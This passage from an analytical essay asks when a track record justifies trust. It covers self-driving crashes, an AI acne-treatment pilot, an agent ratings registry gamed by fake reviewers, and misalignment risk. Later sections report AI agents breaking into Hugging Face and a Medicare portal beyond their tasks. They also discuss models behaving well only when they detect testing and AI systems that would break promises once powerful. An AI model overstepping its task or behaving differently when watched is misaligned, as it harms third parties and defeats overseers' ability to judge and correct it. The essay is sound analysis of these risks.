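An earlier crash suggests how the DMV might have responded to an openly reported failure. In August 2023, a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency, and the taxi's passenger was injured. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation but let it keep its permits. The October collision was much worse, so the crash itself must explain some of the DMV's harsher response. A crash can also lead a state to suspend a company's testing when the company has concealed nothing. Arizona suspended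 Uber's testing within days after one of the company's test cars killed a pedestrian there in 2018.

It seems most likely that Cruise would have faced a recall, and probably a suspension, even if it had described everything on the first morning. By staying silent, it lost the chance to return to the road quickly. A regulator normally lets cars return once the company has shown that it has fixed the fault, and most of the evidence for this comes from the company. The DMV had just learned that it could not assume Cruise's account was complete. A failure of honesty was harder to repair than a failure of competence, as it was for the accountant accused of fraud.

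It is less certain that the concealment caused Cruise to close. GM said it was leaving because a taxi service would take too much time and money to expand in an increasingly competitive market, and it might have decided that anyway. But Cruise was mostly off the road in the year after the collision while Waymo expanded, which probably hurt its prospects.

### Who keeps the record

Waymo's crash record depends on the same federal reporting rules that Cruise broke. A dishonest report distorts a record less when the record is long. Waymo's figures imply about 182 injury crashes, 841 fewer than human drivers would have had. If Waymo were no safer than human drivers, it would have to be hiding 841 injury crashes, more than four for every one it reported. That is hard to believe, because each crash would have injured someone, and often led to a police report and the involvement of a lawyer.

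Waymo's record on serious injuries would be easier to distort. The company classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. If six unknown cases turned out to be serious, the total would rise from about three to nine, and the reduction would fall from 95 to 84 per cent.

Adding one missing case of serious harm to a record of 100 acne patients would raise the upper limit on the rate of serious harm from 3 per cent to 4.7 per cent. Nolla would also no longer meet the condition of zero serious adverse events for moving to the next stage. The company therefore has a reason to see a doubtful case as unrelated to the treatment, and it also compiles the record. Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's AI office, told KSL that companies send monthly reports with "the number of patients that they've served, any outcomes they've observed". Patients who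 stop using the app may have had side effects that no one observed.

Utah's agreement with Nolla allows for outside auditors vetted by the state, and officials added independent checks of the reported data to the Doctronic pilot after it began. An auditor can compare the reports with the patients' files, but can't find a harm that no patient or physician wrote down.

The company must also have more to lose by hiding a failure than by reporting it. Fines of $2.1 million would hardly deter a company whose owner has invested $10 billion in it, but the risk of losing its permits would. Nolla could lose the state's permission to prescribe, and a patient could sue it. The AI system cannot be punished in any comparable way, so even a record made up entirely of its own outcomes is only as reliable as the people who report them.

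A record also becomes less useful as the task changes. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, hopes to offer the service from the age of 13 and sees promise in using AI to treat urinary tract infections and influenza. Results from five hundred adults with mild acne would be poor evidence of how well the software would treat a teenager with a fever, even if it behaved the same way. A more capable system might also behave differently when the stakes were higher, which a record of low-risk cases could not reveal.

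## A public ratings registry for AI agents

Waymo and Nolla could lose their permits, and a regulator who doubts their records knows whom to ask. But an AI agent that sells translations or market data over the internet may be identifiable only by an account number. In January 2026, a group of developers launched a public registry where customers, including other agents, can look up such an agent's ratings before hiring it.

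### How the registry works

The registry follows ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers hold copies of, so nobody can quietly alter an old entry. According to Singh's guide *ERC-8004* (2026), people from the Ethereum Foundation, Google, the wallet maker MetaMask and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase wrote the standard.

Suppose a woman's AI agent needs a contract translated and finds another agent offering to do it for $2. In the identity register, the translation agent has a number and usually a link to a file describing what it does and how to reach it. The reputation register holds its ratings, each a number with up to two labels, such as "uptime" or "quality". The standard also provides for a register of independent checks, where someone who reran the job could record whether the results matched. Xiong, Li and colleagues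 (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no working version of this third register by mid-May 2026.

An agent's registered owner and operator may not rate it, but anyone else may, even if they have never used it. An owner can evade this rule by rating the agent from a second account. The standard's specification warns that fake accounts can distort a plain average. Customers are expected to count only the reviewers they have reason to believe, and other people are expected to build services that identify those reviewers.

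### Empty entries and suspect ratings

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file listing a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
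| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no rating left after removing the fakes | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of leaving a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Only about 7 per cent of the 173,473 registered agents offered a service that a customer could try to use. Most of the others were placeholders. Registering placeholders is not necessarily dishonest, since a platform may register names in bulk and hand them out later. The platform Nookplot, for example, registered 6,975 names on Base and handed out all but 66. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations and little activity.

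To find fake reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced which account first funded each reviewer's account, and flagged reviewers who shared a source. Shared funding does not prove fraud, because a company that honestly tests agents might pay for all its reviewing accounts from one wallet. But the largest groups also went through long lists of agents, leaving the same scores with the same labels, and one reviewer rated a single agent 1,181 times.

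Only about 6,000 of the 34,461 rated agents had any ratings left once those flagged as fake were removed. Among agents that kept some ratings, the fakes had typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The study did not examine whether anyone had lost money by believing the fake ratings.

Even honest ratings would have been hard to use. Some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100 under the same label, and some entries recorded an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry also accepted almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

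A limit of 100 on each rating would prevent that, but it would still be cheap to raise an average. An agent with *n* ratings averaging *m* can reach a target *t* with

*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

perfect ratings. If it has 20 ratings averaging 80, it needs 20 more at 100 to reach 90, and on Base these would cost its owner about 5 cents. Most agents have so few ratings that the median agent needed only one. The median agent on Base had received 70 cents in payments, about 259 times the cost of that one rating.

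On eBay, a rating follows a sale, but at least 98.7 per cent of this registry's ratings on each blockchain came without evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a real payment or job. That would help less than it seems to if an owner can pay his own agent from a second account, because he gets the money back and the fake rating costs him only the transaction fees.

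### Eight conditions for a reputation

Better rules could fix many of these faults, and the registry was less than four months old when Xiong and colleagues stopped collecting data. But *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that reputation cannot work for agents built on language models, whatever the rules.

They describe reputation as a loop in which people observe how someone behaves and treat him accordingly, and the prospect of better or worse treatment influences what he does next. They draw eight conditions for this loop from research in economics, biology and computer science, and argue that AI agents undermine all of them.

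| Condition | What it requires | How an agent can fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The party that earned the ratings is the one now on offer | Its operator can replace the model, instructions or memory and keep the name |
| Continuity of behaviour | Past conduct predicts future conduct | New instructions can change its conduct at once |
| Repeated dealing | The same parties meet again | The name comes back, perhaps with a different system behind it |
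| Memory | The party and the community both remember what happened | The model does not learn from a job, and its operator can erase its stored notes |
| Observation | Other people can find out how the party behaves | It may behave differently when nobody is testing it |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | Losing a good name is costly enough to change conduct | A bad rating does not by itself change the model |
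| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | A new name costs very little |
| Learning from others | People see someone punished and take care to avoid the same fate | Other agents do not notice the punishment |

A diamond dealer met nearly all of these conditions just by having one body, a face that other dealers knew and a living to lose. Hu and colleagues think every condition depends on having a body that persists and can suffer. Their title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states. Courts have long disagreed about who should answer for what such a person does, and Hu and colleagues think agents are a harder case because they do not share one body, as the personality states do.

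Some of the failures arise directly because an agent's parts can be replaced. If an operator puts a different model behind a well-rated name, returning customers are no longer dealing with the party that earned the ratings. If new names are easy to get, an operator with a bad record can abandon its name. Hu and colleagues also describe a faster fraud, in which an agent completes thousands of trivial jobs in a few hours and then uses its excellent record to steal from one large customer.

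The argument is weaker on memory, sanctions and learning from others. A language model may forget a bad rating as soon as the conversation ends, but its operator will remember the lost income. The operator can also read about another who lost all his customers, and take more care. A reputation doesn't seem to require suffering either, only somebody who changes course when business falls, and a desire for profit is enough to make an operator do that.

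Hu and colleagues consider the objection that companies have reputations without having bodies. They answer that people bear the consequences of a company's misconduct, since shareholders lose money, executives can face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. But an agent's owner can also lose money when the agent cheats. Their argument is therefore strongest against agents whose misconduct has no consequences for any person, and against ratings that are attached to an agent's name and don't affect its owner.

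### When the parts behind a name change

Customers can be slow to notice a change of model. Suppose an agent has succeeded at 990 of its first 1,000 jobs, and its operator then switches to a cheaper model that succeeds only 80 per cent of the time. The agent's overall success rate is still 97.3 per cent 100 jobs after the switch, and 89.5 per cent after 1,000. Meanwhile, the operator keeps charging a price based on the old model's performance.

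The operator could also sell the name. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* makes each identity a token that its owner can transfer along with its public history. In the standard's discussion thread, one developer objected that buying such a token does not guarantee the same results.

Restaurants replace their cooks and still have reputations. Diners may eat badly for a few weeks after a good chef leaves, but the owner then loses business and has a reason to find a better chef. A reputation can therefore survive changes of parts if the person who chooses the parts stays and suffers when they are bad, though diners would still want to know that the chef has left.

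A registry can detect such changes by giving recent ratings more weight. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) built a ratings service called Cairn, in which a rating loses half its weight every three days. Two weeks after the switch to the cheaper model, the old model's successes would count for about 4 per cent of their original weight. In simulations, agents that began well and then turned bad usually got caught and lost most of their business. But bad ratings fade just as quickly as good ones, so these agents later attracted customers again, until new ratings exposed them.

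Cairn's scores also depend on honest reviewers. In the simulations, the scores stayed accurate while dishonest reviewers were in the minority, but became almost useless once their share approached half. On Base, Xiong and colleagues flagged nine in ten reviewers.

Hu and colleagues suggest tying an agent's name to its parts, so that any change to its model, instructions, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and reset its reputation. Cryptographic proofs might let an operator show which version is running without revealing how it works. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to decide how large a change must be to count. An agent that takes notes on its customers changes its memory with every job, so a strict rule would never let it build a record. If the rule covered only the model, an operator could rewrite the instructions and keep the agent's reputation.

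A gentler rule would keep the full history but list each version's results separately. Customers would then see that the old version succeeded at 990 of 1,000 jobs and the new one at 80 of 100. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* likewise recommends that an agent's identity include its operator and its model or software version. At present, operators don't have to disclose the version. Under this rule they could still misstate it, but customers could hold that lie against them.

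### When an agent would lose by cheating

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either serve its customers honestly for a fee or steal what they have entrusted to it and start again. The only assumption about the agent is that whoever makes the decision wants more money, so economists can ask whether cheating is profitable without settling what an agent is.

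In a simplified version of their model, customers entrust an agent with $1,000 a week. It earns a 6 per cent fee, or $60, and could steal 70 per cent of the money, or $700. Returning to the market after a theft costs $50. These proportions are the ones the researchers use in their main simulations. Suppose also that the agent has a 95 per cent chance each week of still being in business the next. Counting this week's fee, honest work is then worth

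$60 / (1 − 0.95) = $1,200

If the agent steals and its new name never attracts any business, it ends up with $650. Reputation is enough to deter theft in this case, and the same condition kept diamond dealers honest.

The result changes if a new name can quickly win customers. Suppose the agent earns nothing after the theft until the fifth week, when its full business returns. That future business is worth 0.95⁵ × $1,200, or about $929, so one theft followed by honest work brings in $1,579. Stealing is then more profitable than staying honest, and would stop being so only if the new name needed at least 16 weeks to recover.

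A deposit can make up for a short recovery. Suppose the agent must deposit $500, which it forfeits if it steals. Being unable to use that money for anything else costs the agent, say, $5 a week.

| Situation | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing once, then working honestly |
|---|---|---|
| A new name never attracts business | $1,200 | $650 |
| A new name recovers in the fifth week | $1,200 | $1,579 |
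| The same, with a $500 deposit that costs $5 a week | $1,100 | $1,001 |
| The same, with a $500 deposit that costs $25 a week | $700 | $692 |

With the cheaper deposit, honesty is again more profitable than dishonesty, by $99. With the more expensive one, it is barely more profitable, and the honest agent's weekly profit falls from $60 to $35. Gatta and colleagues also find that a larger deposit gives honest agents less reason to spend money on quality, because each additional customer brings in less profit. They suggest accepting deposits that earn interest while locked away.

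A good reputation can also make theft more attractive, because customers entrust more money to an agent with better ratings. In this example, each extra dollar of weekly business adds 70 cents to what the agent could steal and $1.20 to what it could earn honestly over time. If its chance of lasting another week were 90 per cent instead of 95, the extra dollar would add only 60 cents in honest earnings, less than the 70 cents it adds to the possible theft, so better ratings would strengthen the agent's incentive to steal.

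A deposit works even if the customer doesn't know who owns the agent and the model has no memory. Hu and colleagues accept that large enough deposits could make fake identities unprofitable, but regard this as economic regulation rather than reputation. That distinction is fair, but it may not matter to a customer worried about her $1,000.

Someone must also decide when the agent forfeits the deposit. In the model, theft is unmistakable, but a customer may falsely complain about a good translation to avoid paying for it. A market with deposits therefore needs something like the diamond dealers' arbitrators, and both sides must accept their rulings.

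### Small jobs first

Customers can also limit how much a new agent can steal. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), which sets out a design for how agents should hand work to each other, proposes what it calls graduated authority. An agent with a poor or short record would work under supervision and handle only small sums, and would get more freedom as its record improved.

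In the example above, this would lengthen the time a thief needed to get back to $1,000 a week. If the limits rose slowly enough, honesty would pay even without a deposit. The wait would have to be somewhat longer than 16 weeks, because the thief would earn a little under the new name in the meantime. Honest newcomers would have to wait just as long. Their wait is much like the dues that Friedman and Resnick thought unavoidable where people can easily take new names.

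Tomašev and colleagues also want to replace the single score with a set of signed credentials, each for a particular skill, such as translating legal documents. Otherwise an agent can earn a high score by accepting only easy work. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, illustrate the problem with two agents competing to check a financial program that controls $10 million. The first has fixed 500 bugs with a 92 per cent success rate, but only automatic scanners have checked its ten security jobs. The second has less experience overall, but it has done 30 security audits, all checked by experts, with an 85 per cent success rate. A system that combined all of each agent's work into one score would probably choose the first agent, while Chishti and colleagues would choose the second.

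Both papers propose designs but report no results from real customers. A credential is also only as reliable as its signer, and a signer who loses nothing if the credential proves false has much less reason to be careful than a diamond dealer who had to answer for the visitor he introduced.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose automatically cancelling an agent's permissions if its reputation suddenly falls. This could stop a hijacked agent before it does much damage. But where a bad rating costs a fraction of a cent, as on Base, a competitor could use bad ratings to get an honest agent's permissions cancelled.

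### An owner who has to answer

Many of these difficulties would shrink if every agent had a known principal accountable for it. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each principal instead of each account, so that a company with a hundred reviewing accounts would count as one reviewer. They would also extend the ban on rating one's own agent to every account the owner has funded.

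*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) reviews how several disciplines understand accountability. An accountable party has to explain itself and face a possible penalty. It usually also has to answer questions about its explanation, and some writers add that it should repair the harm it caused. To be answerable, a principal therefore needs not only its name on a form but also records of what its agent did, someone who can respond to a complaint, and enough money to pay for the damage.

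An anonymous owner who has put down a deposit can pay, but nobody can question him. A registered company with proper records can pay and be questioned. But a dishonest owner could set up a new company for each agent, which would cost him more than opening an account but perhaps less than he hoped to steal. The registry would have to check who controlled each company, as banks do with their business customers.

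With such checks in place, most of the eight conditions hold again, but for the principal rather than the agent. The company still exists after it changes the model, remembers complaints, minds losing customers, and cannot easily change its name. The agent's behaviour may still not be continuous, because the next model may be worse than the last, but the company would now have a reason to test it first.

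It is then the company's reputation that keeps conduct in check, and the agent's ratings work more like a product's test results. A customer can rely on the agent because of those results, but she can trust only the company.

This gives a company that runs many agents more to lose. Suppose it has forty agents like the one in the example. If one of them steals $700 and customers abandon all forty, the company loses future fees worth $48,000. Even if all forty stole on the same day, they would take only $28,000. If customers blamed only the agent that stole, the company would have no more to lose than the owner of a single agent.

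Hu and colleagues reply that principals are becoming harder to find. When one agent hires another, which hires a third, the person at the top may be blamed for something she could neither see nor control. Builders have a similar problem with subcontractors. A homeowner complains to the builder she hired, and the builder pursues the electrician. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for agents, in which each would check the work of the agent it hired and send a signed report to whoever had hired it. This works as long as every agent in the chain has somebody behind it who can pay.

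Some agents may have nobody to answer for them. An owner can abandon an agent that keeps running, and Hu and colleagues describe agents that control their own money and create further agents. One response, which they attribute to Arbel and colleagues, is a new kind of company that an AI system would run and people would own. Hu and colleagues call this constructive, but point out that it makes the owners liable without giving the agent a reputation. For agents in general, they would replace reputation with software that monitors every action and blocks harmful ones. Someone would still have to run that software and answer for its mistakes.

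A marketplace could refuse agents without a principal, as the diamond club refused visitors whom no member would introduce. That would defeat part of the purpose of ERC-8004, which was to let strangers deal with each other without a gatekeeper. Customers could still use agents without a principal for work that somebody can check before paying. Gatta and colleagues describe a related standard, ERC-8183, which holds back the customer's payment until an evaluator approves the job. This is adequate protection for someone buying a list of flight prices, but much less useful to someone buying a program with a flaw that nobody discovers until a year after the agent was paid.

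## What a capable model's good record shows

The companies that build the most capable AI models also use them internally, on their own code and computer systems, where a model with bad aims could do far more harm than an acne cream or a $2 translation. When these companies decide how much to let a model do, they rely partly on how it and earlier models have behaved, mostly in tests and on ordinary tasks. People disagree about how well this behavior predicts what a model would do if it had the chance to do something drastic.

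Researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic publishes reports on the risk that misalignment will lead to catastrophe, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's estimate of sabotage risk has risen even as its models' record has grown longer. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company has since raised its estimate from "very low" to "low".

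In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. In August, Anthropic discovered an incident from January that involved an early version of the same model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a security test. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The incident does not contradict METR's statement, which was about public use, but it does show that the model's record in March was worse than it appeared.

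Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues for the "low" rating by claiming that models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that it has missed is very unlikely. It bases the last claim partly on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, much as Waymo uses miles driven on earlier software as evidence about newer versions. The report acknowledges that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

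Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

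Parents may leave a toddler in a room with a locked medicine cabinet because she cannot open it. That is a good reason, but it doesn't depend on her record of leaving medicines alone, and it stops applying once she can use a key. METR's main reason for thinking the risk is low also rests on inability, so it may not hold for the next model. METR's doubt about Anthropic's methods matters even more for a track record, because a clean record means little if the people keeping it would have missed the failures.

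Outsiders can find it hard to check such judgements even when an evaluator has seen a great deal. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of the assessment. Unlike a diamond dealer who vouched for a visitor, METR would lose only some of its reputation if it was wrong.

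### OpenAI's cases and the Medicare breach

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing on security problems broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, though nobody had told them to attack an outside organisation. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing on AI agent incidents that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

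Those facts have often come late. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the Hugging Face investigation, who said that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI. Another group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, although some employees said they had known for weeks.

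A breach in Australia is better documented, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarizes them. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

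| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has found and recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
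| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national security officials hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public | 97 |

AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives a different date for the breach, 18 July, citing Albanese, and reports that the portal held aggregate figures on health spending. Albanese said no personal information seemed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), so the direct harm was probably small. But three other government systems may also have been affected, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026).

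Nobody had asked the agent to break into anything, so it overstepped its task, like the babysitter in Baier's example who painted the nursery. Australia had not hired the agent, so it was in the position of a passer-by who never chose to take the risk. Australia could still hold OpenAI to some commitments. A company is bound not to break into other people's computers, and if its agent does so, the company should warn the owner promptly.

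OpenAI had to answer for the breach. Albanese told its chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed, and said publicly that the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the breach, which suggests poor supervision, and four more weeks to send an email, which is harder to excuse. The Australian government then took another nine days to get the news from an agency's inbox to the prime minister's office.

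The consequences have been mainly political. The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. An expert quoted by Scimex (2026) after the Hugging Face attack said that institutions must not use "the AI went rogue" to avoid responsibility. In the Medicare case, blaming the agent would have been pointless, since only OpenAI could give the warning, change the agent or supervise it better.

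### How many chances to misbehave

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Nineteen cases in a single billion runs would be about one in 53 million. But the rate that matters is how often agents misbehave when they can, and an agent that spends a run solving equations offline has no opportunity to break into a health agency.

Anthropic's figures show how large the difference can be. After it discovered the January incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. It found the four serious incidents it already knew of and no others as severe, which is a rate of one in 120 million. A first scan had picked out only 9.2 million of those transcripts as showing signs of internet access, and the rate among them is one in 2.3 million.

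The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a much higher rate in a hacking exercise. It ran the exercise 43 times with Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access but not the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally available models. In nine runs, or 21 per cent, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

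Most people will never use a model under the conditions of a hacking exercise, so the 21 per cent does not estimate how often Mythos 5 misbehaves in general. But a good record across hundreds of millions of transcripts may simply reflect that the model had few chances to do much harm. Someone deciding whether to give such a model real power over computer systems therefore learns more from those 43 runs than from the transcripts.

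Companies also have an interest in how people interpret their incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a statement it later walked back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled this better. The original explanation is partly right, because a model that believes it is in a simulation has some excuse for attacking what it finds there. The misconfiguration explains how the model could reach real systems, but not what it would have done if it had known they were real.

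### The opportunist who waits

Even a complete and accurate record can mislead. Suppose that 10 per cent of AI systems are opportunists, which misbehave in one task in 1,000, and that the others never misbehave. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are then opportunists. The chance that one of them gets through 1,000 tasks without misbehaving is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so 37 of the 100 will have a clean record, as will all 900 of the others. If all anyone knows about a system is that it has completed 1,000 clean tasks, the chance that it is an opportunist is

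37 / (37 + 900) ≈ 4 per cent

The record has cut the risk by more than half. Now suppose instead that the opportunists behave perfectly until the stakes are high. All 100 get through the 1,000 ordinary tasks, and the chance is

100 / (100 + 900) = 10 per cent

If a capable model knows it is being checked and would behave well whether or not it was trustworthy, even a million clean tasks would not change how confident we should be in it. In the same way, fifty honest dealings can't distinguish an honest trader from a cheat who knows that customers are checking.

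In practice there might be opportunists of both kinds. The middle column of the table assumes that half of them wait.

| Clean ordinary tasks | Chance of an opportunist if none wait | If half wait | If all wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 7.1% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 0.07% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 0% | 5.3% | 10% |

In the mixed case, ordinary tasks soon expose the careless opportunists, and nearly all the opportunists left after 5,000 tasks are patient ones. More ordinary work then adds almost no evidence about whether a model is an opportunist.

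This matters most when a system could do a lot of damage. Suppose a company would gain $10,000 by letting a system manage an account that holds $1 million, and an opportunist would certainly empty it. The company should agree only if the chance that the system is an opportunist is below about 1 per cent. About 2,400 clean tasks are enough to show this if opportunists do not wait, but no number of ordinary tasks is enough if even half of them do.

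The argument also applies to a system that isn't plotting. Such a system may have a fault that appears only in situations it has never met, such as having control of a whole company's computers. Anthropic includes this kind of context-dependent misalignment among the things it may have underestimated. The system's ordinary record would look the same whether it was waiting for an opportunity or had never been in the situation that brings out the fault.

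The 10 per cent figure is invented, so the argument doesn't establish that patient opportunists are common. If there were good reasons to put the figure at one in a million, a company could reasonably accept the risk for most purposes. But the record of ordinary tasks couldn't provide those reasons.

Testers can get some of that evidence by staging high-stakes situations, but only if the system mistakes them for real ones. METR warned in March that Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of its alignment tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they realised they were being tested.

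If a patient opportunist recognises four in five staged situations as tests and misbehaves in the rest, ten clean results would reduce the chance that a system is an opportunist from 10 per cent to 1.2 per cent. If it recognises 99 in 100, they would reduce the chance only to 9.1 per cent. These figures assume that each test has an independent chance of fooling it. If all ten contain the same giveaway, they may provide no more evidence than one.

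### Why an AI might not keep its promises

A person who suspects that someone is waiting for a chance to take a large prize can ask him to promise not to take it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* that this would not work with an AI system that later became superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people. They imagine a young system that offers humanity a good future in return for being allowed to grow.

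Yudkowsky and Soares first ask why people keep promises they would gain by breaking. Keeping one's word earns a good reputation, but the benefit is often distant. Natural selection could more easily give people a general dislike of lying and cheating than make them keep their word only when doing so would benefit them in the long run. An honest person may therefore keep a promise to someone who can no longer help or harm her. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training an AI system would happen to produce the same dislike. A capable system could recognize when a good reputation was useful and act accordingly, without caring about promises for their own sake.

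The system would also have no practical reason to keep its word. Once it was powerful enough, nobody could punish it for breaking a promise, so it would be like a diamond dealer making his last deal with no heir to inherit his reputation. Its position would also resemble that of European colonists who broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes were too weak to resist.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that some AI systems might sincerely commit themselves, but they think people could not tell which ones. Suppose a working used car is worth $10,000 to a buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and a salesman asks $8,000. The buyer should pay only if the car has at least an 80 per cent chance of working. A salesman who can recognise mechanics might sell good cars to them and broken ones to everybody else. An ordinary buyer could then learn nothing from his excellent record with mechanics.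 Yudkowsky and Soares think people are in the ordinary buyer's position with AI systems, because people cannot examine a system well enough to know what it will do when it is more powerful.

The argument is about superintelligent systems. Its proponents accept that weaker ones may keep deals, especially if trained to talk like honourable people, but expect a system to stop doing so as it becomes much more capable. The later system might not regard itself as bound by the earlier one's promise, just as few adults feel bound by what they promised at age four. A similar problem arises when an operator replaces the model behind a well-rated name, because the rating is based on the old model's behaviour.

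Yudkowsky and Soares do not think this entitles people to cheat AI systems. They object, for example, to users who promised ChatGPT money for a better answer and never meant to pay.

Their account of human honour is plausible, and it explains why a person's good record means more than an AI's. Someone who returns a lost wallet probably has a dislike of stealing that would also lead them to return a fuller one. An AI system that returns the wallet may have a similar disposition, or may have learned only that returning wallets gets approval. But they give no direct evidence that training will fail to produce something close enough to honour. They infer it from how differently evolution and training work.

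### People, training and inspection

People can also wait for a large prize before betraying someone's trust. A treasurer may keep perfect accounts for twenty years and then empty the pension fund, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention rulers who betrayed their backers as soon as they no longer needed them. The danger is therefore not unique to machines, but that offers little reassurance about AI. Employers know from long experience how often treasurers steal, and they limit the damage by requiring a second signature or an audit. Nobody has comparable experience with powerful AI systems, and the same model may be at work in thousands of places at once.

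A stronger reply is that developers choose what to train a model to do. Evolution favoured honesty only so far as it helped people leave descendants, but a developer can reward honesty directly, even where a lie would have gained more. This could make patient opportunists much rarer. The reply is somewhat persuasive for today's models, since even Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training may lead weaker systems to keep deals. But trainers can reward only what they see. If they mistake a lie for an honest answer, they reward the lie, and the model may learn to avoid getting caught. Jurkovic and colleagues did not rely mainly on alignment training when they agreed that the risk was low, which suggests that this reply cannot yet justify giving a model great power.

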